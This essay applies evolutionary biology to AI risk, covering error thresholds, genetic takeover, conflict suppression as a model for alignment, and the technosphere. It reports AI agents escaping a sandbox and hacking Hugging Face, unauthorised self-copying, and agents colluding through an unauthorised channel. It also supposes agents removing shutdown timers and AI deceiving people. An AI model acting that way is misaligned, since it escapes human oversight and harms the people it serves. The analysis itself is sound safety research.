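Boudry condensed his objections into a letter to the journal, arguing that AI is not yet a Darwinian threat. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry begin their *Reply to Boudry* (2 July 2026) with the precautionary principle. Under this principle, as worded in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think the possible collapse of society justifies acting on the worst outcome that experts consider possible.

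In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry replies that precaution can also do harm. He cites the suspension of the AstraZeneca vaccine over blood clots, even though COVID caused far more of them. Yet he also supports banning the release of self-replicating agents. The disagreement over precaution therefore matters little for that ban, which would take away hardly anything people use. It matters much more for rules restricting published models, because thousands of researchers and companies rely on them.

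Müller and colleagues also argue that people will have to judge complex AI systems by their behaviour, as a breeder judges a dog, because they can't tell from the weights what effect a change will have. Testing behaviour is a poor way to find rare failures. If an agent does something disastrous once in a million tasks, a test of 10,000 tasks has about a 1 percent chance of revealing it, but the agent would fail about 100 times in 100 million tasks for customers. Boudry agrees that this is a risk but says that breeders have always worked this way. This is true, but a company can install a faulty model everywhere on the same day, whereas a bad litter of puppies affects only one place.

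They also disagree about deception. Müller and colleagues say that deception, whether it evolved or emerged in training, gives AI leverage over people, which a system could use to gain the ability to replicate. Boudry says current models only appear to deceive, because they learned from writing by people who do. A moth with false eyes on its wings has no intentions either, but its genes spread if the trick works. He says a deployed model's future, by contrast, does not depend on how well it deceives anyone. Developers tend to retrain models they catch deceiving, so deception usually hurts a model's prospects. This applies only to deception that developers catch. In the Price equation example, the agents that hid mistakes spread because customers did not notice the deception.

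In a comment on the essay, one reader objected that agents running on OpenAI models had recently broken out of a sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain them, and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The incident counts against any suggestion that AI without evolved drives will stay where people put it. It does not show Darwinian evolution, which would require the agents to have left descendants that differed in how well they spread.

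Müller and colleagues report that AI systems have already copied themselves without authorisation, but add that this is "not yet a consequence of evolution". To evolve by natural selection, the copies would also have to keep running, pass on changes that affect how well they spread, and continue over many generations. No example in the exchange shows an AI population doing all of this outside a controlled setting. The Darwin Gödel Machine comes closest in its design, but researchers chose the programming tests that determine which of its agents have offspring, so Boudry is right to class it as breeding.

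Open-ended evolution is even further off, since it would have to keep producing new abilities, whereas Barricelli's numbers settled down. The Brighter Side of News reports that the April article names two thresholds AI has not crossed. One is open-ended Darwinian evolution, which developers' deployment rules still limit. The other is self-maintenance, because people supply the electricity and repair the machines. *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book* recalls Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy, two founders of AI research, arguing that computers would evolve into humanity's successors. It similarly argues that this is impossible unless computers can replicate without any human help and keep getting better at it.

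### Measuring evolvability

If the danger lies in crossing from the breeder to the ecosystem scenario, regulators need some way of telling when a system is about to cross. Rana and Singh, in a letter published eight days after the reply to Boudry, argue that existing rules ask what a model can do and how people intend to use it, but not whether it could become a lineage. They would have assessors look for five things:

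- the ability to copy itself or start new instances;
- memories, prompts, adapters or code that persist from one version to the next;
- ways of producing variation, such as rewriting, merging or further training;
- rewards, benchmarks, market success or anything else that favours some versions;
- access to the outside world, for example through a browser, cloud computers or robots.

The combination matters more than any one item. An office assistant might have a memory, further training and a browser but still be unable to start a copy of itself. It would be firmly under human control, though giving it permission to rent computers would change that.

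Rana and Singh would also require developers of powerful agents to keep records of descent, much as breeders keep pedigrees, covering changes to prompts, memories, tools and adapters. This builds on Müller and colleagues' proposal to treat model variants as genetic material. An investigator who found a dangerous trait in one agent could use the records to trace which others had inherited it. The records would be least useful for escaped copies, which matter most, because nobody would be keeping records for them.

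Rana and Singh call for measurable thresholds, but most of those they propose are prohibitions or safeguards, such as no unsupervised self-deployment and tests of whether an agent accepts being shut down. A better measure might be the average number of lasting copies that each AI copy produces without human approval. Epidemiologists similarly estimate how many new infections each infected person causes, and an outbreak can grow only if the average is above one. With an average below one, an escaped AI population would die out unless it evolved to spread better first.

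## Genetic takeover as a model of AI replacing humans

Evolving AI systems could spread alongside people, as rats and viruses do, without replacing them. Some writers expect machines to go further and displace genes as the main carriers of hereditary information on Earth. They borrow the idea of genetic takeover from a theory about how life began. In a genetic takeover, a new hereditary material arises in the service of an existing one and then replaces it.

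### Clay before genes

In 1966 Graham Cairns-Smith, an organic chemist at the University of Glasgow, proposed that the first genes were clay crystals. Clay grows in layers, and in his model each new layer repeats the defects and patterns of electric charge in the previous one, according to Georgia Tech's *Clays and the Origin of Life*. If a crystal breaks, both pieces can keep growing with the same flaws.

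Some flaws would help their crystals spread. Frozen Evolution's *Organisms may have originally been based on an entirely different principle* gives the example of a clay that dries quickly and crumbles, which could blow away as dust and seed new clay elsewhere. Clay surfaces can also catalyse reactions. If a crystal's flaws helped produce organic molecules that protected it, selection would favour those flaws. Eventually some of the molecules became able to copy themselves and evolved without the clay.

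If a cell's genetic material changed by gradual modification, the cell's machinery would have to read both old and new versions at every stage, so the first genes would have to resemble modern ones. *The Origin of Life*, a page devoted to Cairns-Smith's ideas, points out that a genetic takeover avoids this restriction. The old material only has to make the new one, so the two can be as different as mud and DNA.

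Cairns-Smith's hypothesis has never won mainstream acceptance, partly because it is hard to test, as Science Musings (1987) noted. He cheerfully admitted that he had no hard evidence, The Christian Science Monitor reported in 1985. svobodennarod.eu's *The idea that life began as clay crystals is 50 years old* counts only a handful of experiments in half a century. In one of them, *Test of Cairns-Smith's 'crystals-as-genes' hypothesis* (2007), researchers studied whether crystals of potassium hydrogen phthalate could pass on a pattern of internal faults, much like the holes in a punched card. The substance has nothing to do with the early Earth, so the experiment could test the principle but could not show whether life began this way.

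Scientists take more seriously the weaker idea that clay gathered early life's molecules and helped them react. Bernal suggested in 1949 that these molecules might have come together on clay, according to *Life's Crystal Code*. The clay takeover itself may never have happened, so the replacement of RNA by DNA is a much better precedent for AI.

### Copying errors and the length of a genome

*Microbes as Key Players During Evolution* summarises the standard account, in which DNA replaced RNA as the store of genes. DNA is copied more accurately than RNA, which matters because copying errors limit the length of a genome, as the chemist Manfred Eigen showed in 1971.

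Suppose a genome has L letters, and a cell miscopies each letter with probability ε. The chance of a perfect copy is (1 − ε)ᴸ. Suppose also that an error-free genome leaves σ times as many copies as a mutant does. Bull, Meyers and Lachmann (2005), in *Quasispecies Made Simple*, compare such rivals by multiplying the number of offspring by the fraction without errors. If further errors do the mutants no additional harm, the original version persists only if

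σ(1 − ε)ᴸ > 1

Taking logarithms, and using the fact that ln(1 − ε) is close to −ε when ε is small, gives the maximum length, known as the error threshold:

L ≈ ln σ / ε

With an error rate of 10⁻⁴ and σ of about 2.7, ln σ is 1 and the limit is about 10,000 letters. At that length about 37 percent of copies are perfect, and 2.7 times 0.37 is 1, so the original only just persists. If σ were 10, the limit would rise only to about 23,000 letters. With σ still at 2.7, copying ten times more accurately would raise the limit to 100,000.

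A population that crosses the threshold doesn't necessarily die out. According to Bull and colleagues, it loses its best version to inferior ones that suffer less from mutation. It goes extinct only if even the best version can't replace itself.

RNA viruses fit the formula fairly well. Most make about one error per 10,000 letters, and many of their genomes are roughly that long, according to *RNA Virus Fidelity Mutants*. The longest known RNA virus genome has about 47,000 letters, while some DNA viruses have more than 2.5 million. Coronaviruses have unusually long genomes for RNA viruses, and they have enzymes that correct copying errors. But *A ~40-kb flavi-like virus does not encode a known error-correcting mechanism* (Petrone, Grove and colleagues, 2024) describes a virus from a sea sponge in Sydney Harbour that has about 40,000 letters and no known way of correcting errors.

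At one error per 10,000 letters, fewer than 2 percent of that virus's copies would be perfect. It may copy itself more accurately than most RNA viruses do, or many of its errors may be harmless. According to *Phenotypic error threshold; additivity and epistasis in RNA evolution*, if a fraction λ of mutations is harmless, the limit becomes roughly ln σ / (ε(1 − λ)), so it doubles when half of all mutations are harmless. The figure of 10,000 letters is therefore only a rough guide.

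The limit was much tighter for the earliest life. In *Local Neutral Networks Help Maintain Inaccurately Replicating Ribozymes*, Szilágyi, Kun and Szathmáry (2014) note that an error rate of 1 percent limits a genome to about 100 letters. Such a genome is too short to hold genes that correct errors, but without those genes it can't grow longer. Szilágyi and colleagues found that the problem is less severe for single genes, because real RNA enzymes are short and tolerate many mutations. A whole genome of such genes would still need more accurate copying.

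### How DNA could replace RNA

Longer genomes can't fully explain the switch to DNA. The biologist Patrick Forterre objected that they became possible only after DNA was in use, so they can't explain why DNA first spread. Takeuchi, Hogeweg and Koonin (2011), in *On the Origin of DNA Genomes*, looked for an immediate advantage of DNA. In a world of RNA alone, a molecule that copies others can't be copied while it is working. Parasitic RNA doesn't copy others, so it is always available to be copied and tends to multiply faster.

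Takeuchi and colleagues simulated RNA molecules that could also make a DNA-like material, which stored information but did no chemical work. The material spread even though they gave it no other advantage. It held the instructions for making the working RNA, which no longer had to stop working to act as a template. The new system resisted parasites better, but its extra steps slowed its growth.

In *The emergence of DNA in the RNA world*, Ma, Yu and colleagues (2015) simulated simple cells that kept the genes for four RNA enzymes on an RNA chromosome. They added a fifth enzyme, which turned RNA's building blocks into DNA's. They assumed that DNA was 100 times less likely to break than RNA, half as likely to fold in a way that hinders copying, and ten times less prone to errors.

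When the new enzyme was as active as the others, the system collapsed because the enzyme used up the building blocks that the cells needed for their RNA enzymes. With a weaker version, DNA and RNA chromosomes coexisted for a long time, but then cells without the enzyme started to increase again. DNA took over securely when conditions became worse for RNA. In one run, Ma and colleagues made both materials break ten times as often, as they might in hotter water, and DNA spread from a single cell.

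Ma and colleagues then gave the simulated cells longer genes and better enzymes. When they switched off DNA production, the system collapsed, so the takeover had become irreversible. The cells still made RNA, mostly by copying it from DNA, because RNA did the chemical work. The model's genes were only 8 to 10 letters long, and Ma and colleagues chose DNA's advantages. The simulation therefore shows that such a takeover is plausible, but not that it happened this way.

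*Polyploidy in haloarchaea* describes a proposal that DNA also began in a different role, as a store of phosphate that helped cells when the nutrient was scarce. That would closely resemble Cairns-Smith's theory, in which the new genetic material serves the old one in some other way before taking over.

### Moravec's takeover by culture

In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, applied the idea of genetic takeover to humans. Genes defined our distant ancestors almost completely, but people also depend on culture, which they store in their nervous systems, libraries and computers. Culture still needs people to maintain it, but machines do more of that work every year, and Moravec thought they would eventually handle their own "maintenance, reproduction, and self-improvement". Culture could then pass from one generation of machines to the next, and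 human DNA would "find itself out of a job". He thought this takeover had already begun, and titled a 1989 book chapter "Human Culture: A Genetic Takeover Underway".

Waring and Wood's argument that human inheritance is shifting from DNA to culture is a modern version of Moravec's first step. They expect the shift to produce a new kind of human group, whereas Moravec expected machines to do without humans.

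A paper quoted on the blog On Memetics uses the Price equation to argue against culture breaking free of genetic evolution. Genes may keep some control partly because they influence what people are willing to learn. If a custom stopped its followers from having children, people with an inborn dislike of it would leave more descendants. But this check takes many generations and works only while culture depends on human brains.

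Moravec's comparison has another weakness. When DNA replaced RNA, it could carry on the same genes, because an enzyme can copy an RNA sequence into DNA letter by letter. Machines that replaced people might inherit human science and music, but they would have no use for the genes that build a liver. Moravec called the machines humanity's "artificial progeny", which suggests he thought cultural descent was enough, but evolutionary theory can't settle whether people should agree.

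### Blackmore's third replicator

Susan Blackmore, a British psychologist, reached a similar conclusion without supposing that machines would become like people. Blackmore (2010), in *Temes*, counts genes as the first replicator and memes as the second. Meme is Dawkins's word for anything people copy from one another, such as a song or a way of lighting fires. Blackmore argues that memes competed to use human brains and drove the evolution of bigger brains, rather like parasites that later became partners.

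Susan Blackmore thinks computers are now producing a third replicator, which is digital information that machines store, copy, vary and select. She called it "temes" and later "tremes". Her main example was a search engine, which assembles a new set of pages for each request, though she conceded that people still did most of the varying and selecting. A page of search results is a poor example of a replicator because it usually leaves no copies. A better example today is the training of some language models on text that other models wrote and filtered. Machines do much of the varying, selecting and copying, although people still set up the process.

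Many scholars of culture reject memes altogether. Blackmore lists their objections, including that memes have no clear boundaries, form no lines of descent, and are re-created by each learner instead of copied, as when an apprentice potter re-creates her teacher's skill. Peter Richerson and Robert Boyd, who study cultural evolution, say that "cultural variants are not replicators". In *dreams of memes and replicator machines* (Evolving Thoughts, 2009), the philosopher John Wilkins, once a firm meme enthusiast, complained of "handwaving" in an article by Blackmore.

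Blackmore replies that some memes have clear boundaries and form lineages. The critics' objection about copying is a good argument against memes, but it hardly applies to computers. Digital information could therefore be a real third replicator even if memes are not a real second one.

### What AI would have to do

For AI to replace humans completely, it would have to meet three conditions:

- do the work that people and their genes now do in keeping culture going;
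- copy itself without human help;
- maintain everything that its copying depends on.

AI does a growing share of mental work. It writes programs, translates documents and answers questions that once needed an expert. It does much less physical work, such as laying cables and harvesting crops.

Sherwin thinks AI is moving towards replication with no human involvement "except perhaps the provision of energy", but replication would also require computers. A program can easily copy its own files, but each copy needs a machine to run on. Once a population of programs had filled the available machines, it could grow only if somebody built more.

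Building more machines is the hardest part. A chip factory needs extremely pure silicon and equipment that prints circuits with ultraviolet light. The equipment for the finest circuits comes from one Dutch company, ASML, which buys from thousands of suppliers, and those suppliers need materials and tools of their own. To make these chips without humans, AI would have to run the mines, chemical plants, lens workshops and ships that supply the chip factory, as well as the factory itself.

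Power and repair raise the same difficulty. Somebody has to replace burnt-out transformers and clear fallen trees from power lines. Solar panels could keep some computers running for years without fuel, but they wear out too. If 5 percent of a data centre's computers failed each year and nobody replaced them, fewer than half would work after 14 years, and a broken cooling pump could stop the rest much sooner.

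AI is therefore a long way from maintaining the infrastructure it depends on. Even evolvable AI that had escaped its developers' control could not survive long without the people who look after its computers. Better robots would reduce this dependence. AI systems might also pay or deceive people into doing the work they can't do themselves, which would make the systems harder to remove, but they would still depend on people.

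### Displaced or kept in service

DNA does not meet all three conditions, since it can't copy itself and still depends on RNA and proteins. It was able to take over anyway because it replaced RNA only as the store of genes.

| | Clay to organic molecules (if it happened) | RNA to DNA | Humans to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the old carrier's work | Yes, eventually | Stores genes but leaves the chemical work to others | Much of the mental work, little of the physical |
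| Copies itself without the old carrier | Yes, eventually | No | Software can, but people build the computers |
| Maintains its own support | Yes, eventually | No | No |
| What happens to the old carrier | Disappears from living things | Survives as a working copy | Not settled |

AI could take over, as DNA did, long before it can support itself. AI systems might hold most of what civilisation knows and make most of the important decisions while people still did the repairs. Blackmore expects people to remain useful "not least to run the power stations", but suggests that they may end up as little more than energy suppliers, like mitochondria. *The Next Evolution* notes that Butler found such dependence reassuring, but RNA is a less comforting precedent. Cells need RNA, yet they constantly break down individual RNA molecules and make new ones. Likewise, machines could need human workers in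 general without having a reason to look after any particular person.

In the simulation by Ma and colleagues, an overactive enzyme ruined cells by taking resources from the RNA they still needed. An AI-run economy could similarly destroy itself if it took land and electricity from people before it could manage without them. The enzyme's gene died out when only some cells had it, and the other cells carried on, but the whole system collapsed when every cell had it at once. A closely connected world economy would be more like the second case.

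People could also lose the option of going back to living without AI well before AI became self-sufficient. The simulated cells could no longer return to RNA once they had grown too complex for it, even though their DNA still depended on RNA enzymes. Similarly, a society might rely on AI so heavily to produce food and medicine that switching it off would kill many people, even though the AI still needed people to repair it.

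Ma and colleagues describe a scenario for the origin of DNA that gives some reason to doubt Sherwin's hope that people and machines will settle in different environments. In their scenario, RNA-based creatures in cool seawater tried to reach the nutrients around hot vents on the sea floor, and those with DNA succeeded because DNA survives heat better than RNA. Their descendants grew more complex there, then returned to the cool water and eliminated the RNA-based creatures that had stayed behind.

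## Conflict suppression in transitions and the alignment of AI

An animal's cells descend from microbes that reproduced for themselves, and a cell that starts doing so again can kill the animal. Bodies, complex cells and insect colonies last because they have mechanisms that stop their parts from reproducing at the expense of the whole. Biologists call this conflict suppression. AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in the interests of the people they are supposed to serve, looks like a similar problem. The biological mechanisms might therefore offer ideas for alignment, provided that researchers can identify the parts and the whole in the case of AI.

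### Cheats that win in every group and lose overall

Some bacteria release an enzyme that digests food outside the cell, where any neighbour can absorb it. A cheat makes no enzyme but eats the food, so it divides faster than the cooperators around it. But a group with many cheats has little enzyme and grows slowly. The table gives invented numbers for two such groups.

| | Cheats at the start | Cells after growth | Cheats after growth |
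|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 20 of 100 (20%) | 1,000 | 250 (25%) |
| Group B | 80 of 100 (80%) | 200 | 170 (85%) |
| Both together | 100 of 200 (50%) | 1,200 | 420 (35%) |

The cheats gained five percentage points in each group, yet their overall share fell from 50 to 35 percent, because group A produced five times as many cells as group B. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. According to *Coexistence and cooperation in structured habitats*, biologists have studied it in experiments with engineered microbes.

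The Price equation, which Hendrycks applied to individual AI agents, can also separate what happens between groups from what happens inside them. Frank (2018), in *The Price Equation Program*, gives this version:

Δp̄ = Cov(W, P) + E(W ΔP)

Here P is the share of cheats in a group, W is the group's growth divided by the average growth of all groups, and p̄ is the share of cheats overall. The first term measures selection between groups, and the second measures selection within them. Group A grew 1.67 times as much as the average and group B 0.33 times as much. The first term is therefore −0.20 and the second is +0.05, which add up to the fall of 15 percentage points.

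Selection between groups prevails when the first term outweighs the second, which depends on how much the groups differ. Suppose the groups start with 45 and 55 percent cheats, each extra percentage point of cheats reduces a group's growth by the same amount as before, and the share of cheats still rises by five points in each group. The groups now grow to 667 and 533 cells, and the overall share of cheats rises to 54 percent. With starting shares of 35 and 65 percent, selection at the two levels cancels out.

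Even in the first example, cheats would eventually take over both groups if the groups stayed separate. Cooperators can keep winning only if something keeps making the groups different. One way is to mix all the cells and found new groups from small random samples. If half the cells are cheats and 100 cells found each group, the share of cheats in a new group typically differs from 50 percent by about five points, which is too little for cooperators to keep winning. With ten founders it differs by about 16 points, which is just enough.

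The equation doesn't explain why one group outgrew another. *Beyond formal equivalence* warns that a difference between groups may partly reflect selection among individuals. For example, a firm with honest AI agents might outgrow its rivals only because those agents also happen to write better software.

Gardner (2015), in *The genetical theory of multilevel selection*, argues that groups will look designed for their own success only if selection within them is almost completely abolished. A body needs several mechanisms to come close to this demanding standard.

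### Relatives and single founders

Hamilton's rule gives the condition under which natural selection favours a costly act that helps another individual:

rb > c

Here c is the cost to the helper, b is the benefit to the recipient, and r is their relatedness, which measures how much more likely than chance they are to share the same genes. Full siblings in most animals have a relatedness of one half, so selection favors helping a sibling if the sibling gains more than twice what the helper loses. In the bacterial groups, r is about one divided by the number of founders, or 0.1 with ten founders. *Price's equation made clear* treats selection among relatives and selection among groups as two ways of describing the same process. Most biologists agree, though *Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution* notes that the number of dissenters has grown.

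An animal starts from a single fertilised egg, so its cells have a relatedness of 1 and selection within the body has almost no genetic variation to act on. In *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, Andrew Bourke argues that the first multicellular organisms were therefore free of conflict between cells. Conflict can still arise in a family. If a queen ant mates once, her daughters are on average as closely related to their siblings as they would be to their own young. Selection then favours helping as soon as it produces slightly more siblings than the young a worker gives up. But if one daughter replaces the queen, her sisters must raise nieces and nephews, to whom they are less closely related. The daughters can therefore fight over who breeds even when they agree about helping.

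A developer starts every copy of an AI from a single tested set of weights, much as all of an animal's cells descend from a single egg. Each running copy is a part, and the fleet of copies is the whole. Starting from the same weights keeps the copies alike but does not make the fleet serve people.

### Fair shares and closed lines

Meiosis, the cell division that makes eggs and sperm, normally gives each of a parent's two versions of a gene a 50 percent chance of reaching a given child. *A Test of Evolutionary Policing Theory with Data from Human Societies* lists randomised reproduction among the mechanisms that make cooperation advantageous. When no member of a group can increase its own share of reproduction, each can gain only by increasing the group's total.

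In certain fruit flies, one version of a gene breaks the rule of fair meiosis by disabling the sperm that carry its rival, so it reaches nearly all of a male's offspring even if he has fewer of them. The fly's other genes lose from the reduced fertility and gain nothing, so a mutation elsewhere in the genome that restores fair meiosis can spread. In *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes*, Scott and West (2019) found that suppression becomes more likely and spreads faster the more a selfish gene harms the individual, and that the majority of genes generally prevailed over small "cabals".

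When AI models filter the training text for later models, a model that rated text like its own more highly would pass on more of its habits than their usefulness justified. To prevent this, a developer could have several independent graders choose the text without knowing which model wrote it. Here the part is one model's habits, and the whole is the line of later models. A genome has thousands of places where a suppressor could arise, but an AI company may have only one team checking the data.

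Mitochondria raise a similar problem, because they divide inside the cell. If both parents supplied them, two unrelated lineages would share every cell, and the faster-dividing one could spread even if it produced less energy. In most animals only the mother's mitochondria reach the next generation.

Rainey borrowed this arrangement for his inherited assistants, and it also bears on competition between assistants in one home. Here the assistant is the part, and the household that uses it is the whole. Imagine a woman who has three AI assistants and keeps whichever she opens most often. The one best at getting her attention will win, even if it is the worst at helping her. If she committed to a single assistant, this competition would end, and the assistant's success would depend more on how well her household did. But she could no longer replace a bad assistant with a better one, which could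 easily leave her worse off than the competition did.

Many animals also set aside the cells that will become eggs or sperm early in life. A mutation that makes a skin cell multiply may harm the body, but it dies with the body. Bourke reports a theory of how this separation evolved. Body cells accumulate different mutations, so they are on average more closely related to a lineage that mutates little than they are to one another. Selection can therefore favour leaving reproduction to that lineage.

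In AI, the barrier is that working copies can't alter the developer's master copy. Here the part is a working copy and the whole is the model family. The working copies can still influence the next version if the developer trains it on the conversations that customers rated highest. If some customers gave high ratings because the model flattered them, the next version will flatter more. A developer could prevent this influence by never training on customers' conversations, but would lose much of what it could learn from them.

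### Police with something to lose

Honeybee workers can't mate, but they can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. Other workers usually eat these eggs. A worker's relatedness is 1/4 to the queen's sons, 3/8 to a full sister's sons and 1/8 to a half-sister's sons. A honeybee queen mates with many males, so most workers are half-sisters, and a worker does better if the colony raises the queen's sons instead of other workers' sons. Policing can therefore be strongest in colonies where workers are least related to each other. *The evolution of competition and policing* reports that data from wasps fit this pattern.

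The obvious counterpart is for AI agents to monitor one another. *Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) studied whether this could keep a population of agents working for humans if humans no longer controlled them. In its simulation, each agent is based on a language model, farms either hops or barley, and must trade to brew beer. Each agent then decides how much beer to send to humans and how much to use to expand its farm. Agents follow short written constitutions, which they revise after every round. Farms that expand more than others pass their constitutions on to new farms.

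Agents whose constitution only told them to share soon disappeared. Agents that also refused to trade with anyone who did not share lasted longer. Stricter agents, which traded only with others applying the same rule, also lasted longer, but they collapsed faster once selfish agents became established because they had excluded most trading partners. The most durable were pragmatic enforcers, which shared and excluded others only while they were a large enough majority.

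Chassang points out that his problem is harder than the one evolution solved, because policing among social animals increases the group's offspring, whereas AI agents that send beer to humans slow their own group's growth. In Price equation terms, selection between groups therefore favours selfishness too, and only the enforcers' refusal to trade counteracts this. Chassang's design also assumes that agents can read one another's constitutions before trading, which would be hard to guarantee if an agent could gain by displaying a false one.

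Mohlin, Rigos and Weidenholzer (2023) note in *Emergence of specialized third-party enforcement* that anyone strong enough to punish cheats may also be strong enough to take resources and do nothing in return. In their model, enforcers with public reputations can keep one another honest by sanctioning those who fail to punish. AI monitors would need a similar check, and both people and other monitors would have to be able to see their records.

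### Tumours

A damaged cell usually stops dividing or destroys itself, and many healthy cells die unless their neighbours keep sending them survival signals. An AI counterpart would be an agent that shuts down unless a person renews its permission every few hours. The agent would correspond to the cell, and the organisation that runs it would correspond to the body.

Tumours grow when cells lose these controls, and an agent that could edit its own code might also remove a timer. Müller and colleagues' argument about selection for escape implies that any purge that left such agents running would favour them. Bodies also don't prevent every cancer. Natural selection has mostly kept cancer rare until after people have had their children, which is a much lower standard than anyone would want for AI.

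The table summarises the six counterparts.

| Mechanism | Part and whole in biology | Possible AI counterpart | Part and whole for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single founding cell | Cell in a body | One tested set of weights for every copy | Running copy in a fleet |
| Fair meiosis | Gene in a genome | Independent graders choose training text | One model's habits in a line of models |
| Mitochondria from one parent | Mitochondrion in a cell | One assistant per household | Assistant in a household |
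| Separate germ line | Body cell in a body | Working copies can't alter the master copy | Working copy in a model family |
| Worker policing | Worker in a colony | Agents monitor one another | Agent in an economy that includes people |
| Tumour suppression | Cell in a body | Agents stop unless a person renews permission | Agent in an organisation |

In the first, second and fourth rows, the whole contains no people, so those mechanisms could work perfectly and still produce an orderly population of AI systems that did not benefit people.

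### Partners that are not relatives

People and AI systems share no genes, unlike the cells of a body, so partnerships between species may be a better guide to suppressing conflict between them. Some plants house bacteria in their roots that turn nitrogen from the air into a form the plants can use. If the bacteria supply too little, the plant gives them less oxygen and fewer nutrients, according to *Sharing the sandbox*. Humans could likewise give computing power and money to AI systems that benefit them and withhold both from the rest.

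Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao calculate how accurate such rewards must be in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*. They assume that helping people costs an AI system a fraction c of the resources it would otherwise spend on copying itself. Humans reward helpful systems with probability s and selfish ones with probability 1 − s. Selection then favours full helpfulness if

(2s − 1)B ≥ c

where B is the size of the reward, measured against the resources a selfish system normally earns. This resembles Hamilton's rule, with the accuracy of human judgment in place of relatedness. If helping costs 30 percent of a system's resources and people judge correctly 80 percent of the time, the reward must be at least 50 percent. At 60 percent accuracy it must be 150 percent, and if people are only guessing, no reward is large enough.

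Smaller rewards can still work because copies of a model share weights and computers and may all fail at once. If people then restore the helpful systems first, helpfulness acts as insurance. If restoration is the only reward, the effect is limited. For example, if a shared failure occurs in 2 percent of training cycles and helping carries a 10 percent penalty, selection favours helpful behaviour at most 20 percent of the time. The insurance also loses value as AI systems learn to restore themselves.

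People might also stop judging AI systems. Judging takes effort and everyone benefits from the result, so each person is tempted to leave it to others. When the judging is unreliable, harsh penalties can favour systems that only appear helpful. A plant that penalises its nitrogen-fixing bacteria is harder to fool, because it responds to the nitrogen itself.

### Why parts become simpler

In *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence*, Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2024), most of them then at Google DeepMind, draw on the same biology for a different purpose. They wanted AI systems that keep inventing things instead of running out of human text to learn from. They suggest that societies of interacting agents could supply the new experience, with major transitions as one model.

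In their account, a whole coordinates its parts by shaping the information and incentives that reach them. A developing mammal, for example, produces too many cells and keeps the ones that form the right connections. The researchers cite AI experiments in which one agent similarly got a group of selfish learners to cooperate by adjusting their rewards.

Intelligent parts can be more useful to the whole, but Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues observe that "simpler units are more easily controlled". Parts have repeatedly become simpler during transitions. Mitochondria did, for example, and insects in specialised castes evolved smaller brains. Among social mammals, species whose groups consist of closer relatives also tend to have smaller brains. The team thinks this simplification may limit how inventive the parts can be.

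Applied to AI, the pattern suggests building systems out of narrow programs. One program could read invoices and another could check the totals, and neither would know enough to plan a fraud. But customers often want one assistant that can do everything, which pushes developers towards more capable parts. The pattern looks worse if AI does the coordinating and people are the parts, as in Rainey's comparison of humans to mitochondria, because people would then lose abilities.

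Human culture is the main exception, because people cooperate in huge numbers without having become simple. The team credits language and institutions, which use reputation, punishment and payment to direct self-interested behaviour towards the common good. Institutions may therefore be a better model than bodies for controlling capable AI. But they work partly because people fear prison and need wages, and it isn't clear that an AI system would lose anything it valued if it were fined or fired.

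### Copies of one model as clones

Copies of one AI model resemble the cells of a body more than the workers in a hive, because they start out identical. If the comparison holds, the copies may cooperate with one another more readily than with people.

Hamilton's rule doesn't establish that copies of an AI model will cooperate. It explains why animals evolved to help their relatives, and nobody has bred AI models over many generations to help their own copies. The better argument is about the copies' goals. If a model's goal is some state of the world, such as a particular company's success, every copy has the same goal and it makes no difference which copy achieves it. If each copy instead tries to get the highest score on its own task, the copies are rivals. Copies also diverge as they collect different memories and instructions, somewhat as body cells collect mutations.

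In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that many of the OpenAI agents involved in the Hugging Face intrusion had coordinated through an unauthorised channel. Many others did not join the attack, so a common origin did not make them all behave alike. Chassang thinks that ideas spread among the agents as some persuaded others, and notes that the official reports don't suggest that agents multiplied by copying themselves. If so, neither protecting a master copy nor limiting the number of copies would have stopped the spread. People would have had to monitor or restrict what the agents told one another.

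Similarity among copies of an AI model also weakens policing. Honeybee workers destroy one another's eggs because their interests differ. A copy that checks another copy's work may share its goals and will probably miss the same errors. A model from a different developer would be a better check, though it might have learned some of the same faults from the same public text.

### One civilisation

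The mechanisms that suppress conflict in bodies and colonies evolved because groups with them repeatedly outcompeted groups without them. Bourke adds that lineages in which conflict became overwhelming may have died out, so biologists mostly see the successes. Human civilisation is a single group with no others to differ from, so the first term of the Price equation is zero and only selection within the group remains. Firms and countries do compete, but their success depends on profit and power, which may or may not go with treating people well.

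People can copy a mechanism for suppressing conflict that took evolution millions of years, instead of waiting for selection, and can test it first on simulated populations such as Chassang's. But they may be starting from worse conditions than those earlier transitions did. The biologist Jacobus Boomsma argues that the transitions from cells to bodies and from families to colonies began only in groups whose members' interests already coincided, and that policing came later as a refinement. Bourke disagrees about colonies. He thinks workers may have had to lose the chance to replace the queen before a permanent worker caste could evolve. If Boomsma is right, monitoring and penalties are unlikely to turn people and AI into a harmonious whole when their interests conflict at the outset.

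Even successful conflict suppression would not guarantee that people fared well, because it protects the whole, sometimes at the expense of its parts. The body kills huge numbers of its own cells, and workers in a hive eat eggs laid by other workers. According to *A New Classification Framework to Understand Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality*, natural selection no longer acts on the parts individually once a transition is complete. If people and AI formed such a whole, an engineer who tried to disconnect the AI from the power grid would threaten the whole much as a tumour threatens a body, and conflict suppression would stop her.

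## The technosphere and intelligence as a planetary process

Some scientists study human civilisation much as Vernadsky studied living matter, by asking what it does to the planet as a whole. Peter Haff, a geologist at Duke University, calls it the technosphere. *Technosphere* (Haff, 2023) describes a network that links the world's people with the things they have made. It includes phones, roads and computers, but also farm soil, domestic animals, schools, armies and governments. Haff considers its appearance a major transition in the Earth's development, meaning that the planet gained a new layer comparable to the atmosphere or the biosphere. He does not argue that anything began to reproduce in a new way.

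### A system that nobody steers

People made the artefacts in the technosphere, but nobody designed the whole. Haff (2014), in *Humans and technology in the Anthropocene*, gives six rules for how people relate to it:

- inaccessibility: its large components can't directly influence the people in them;
- impotence: most people can't significantly influence large technological systems;
- control: a person can't control a system that can behave in more ways than he can;
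- reciprocity: a person can interact directly only with systems of his own size;
- performance: most people must do some work that keeps the technosphere running;
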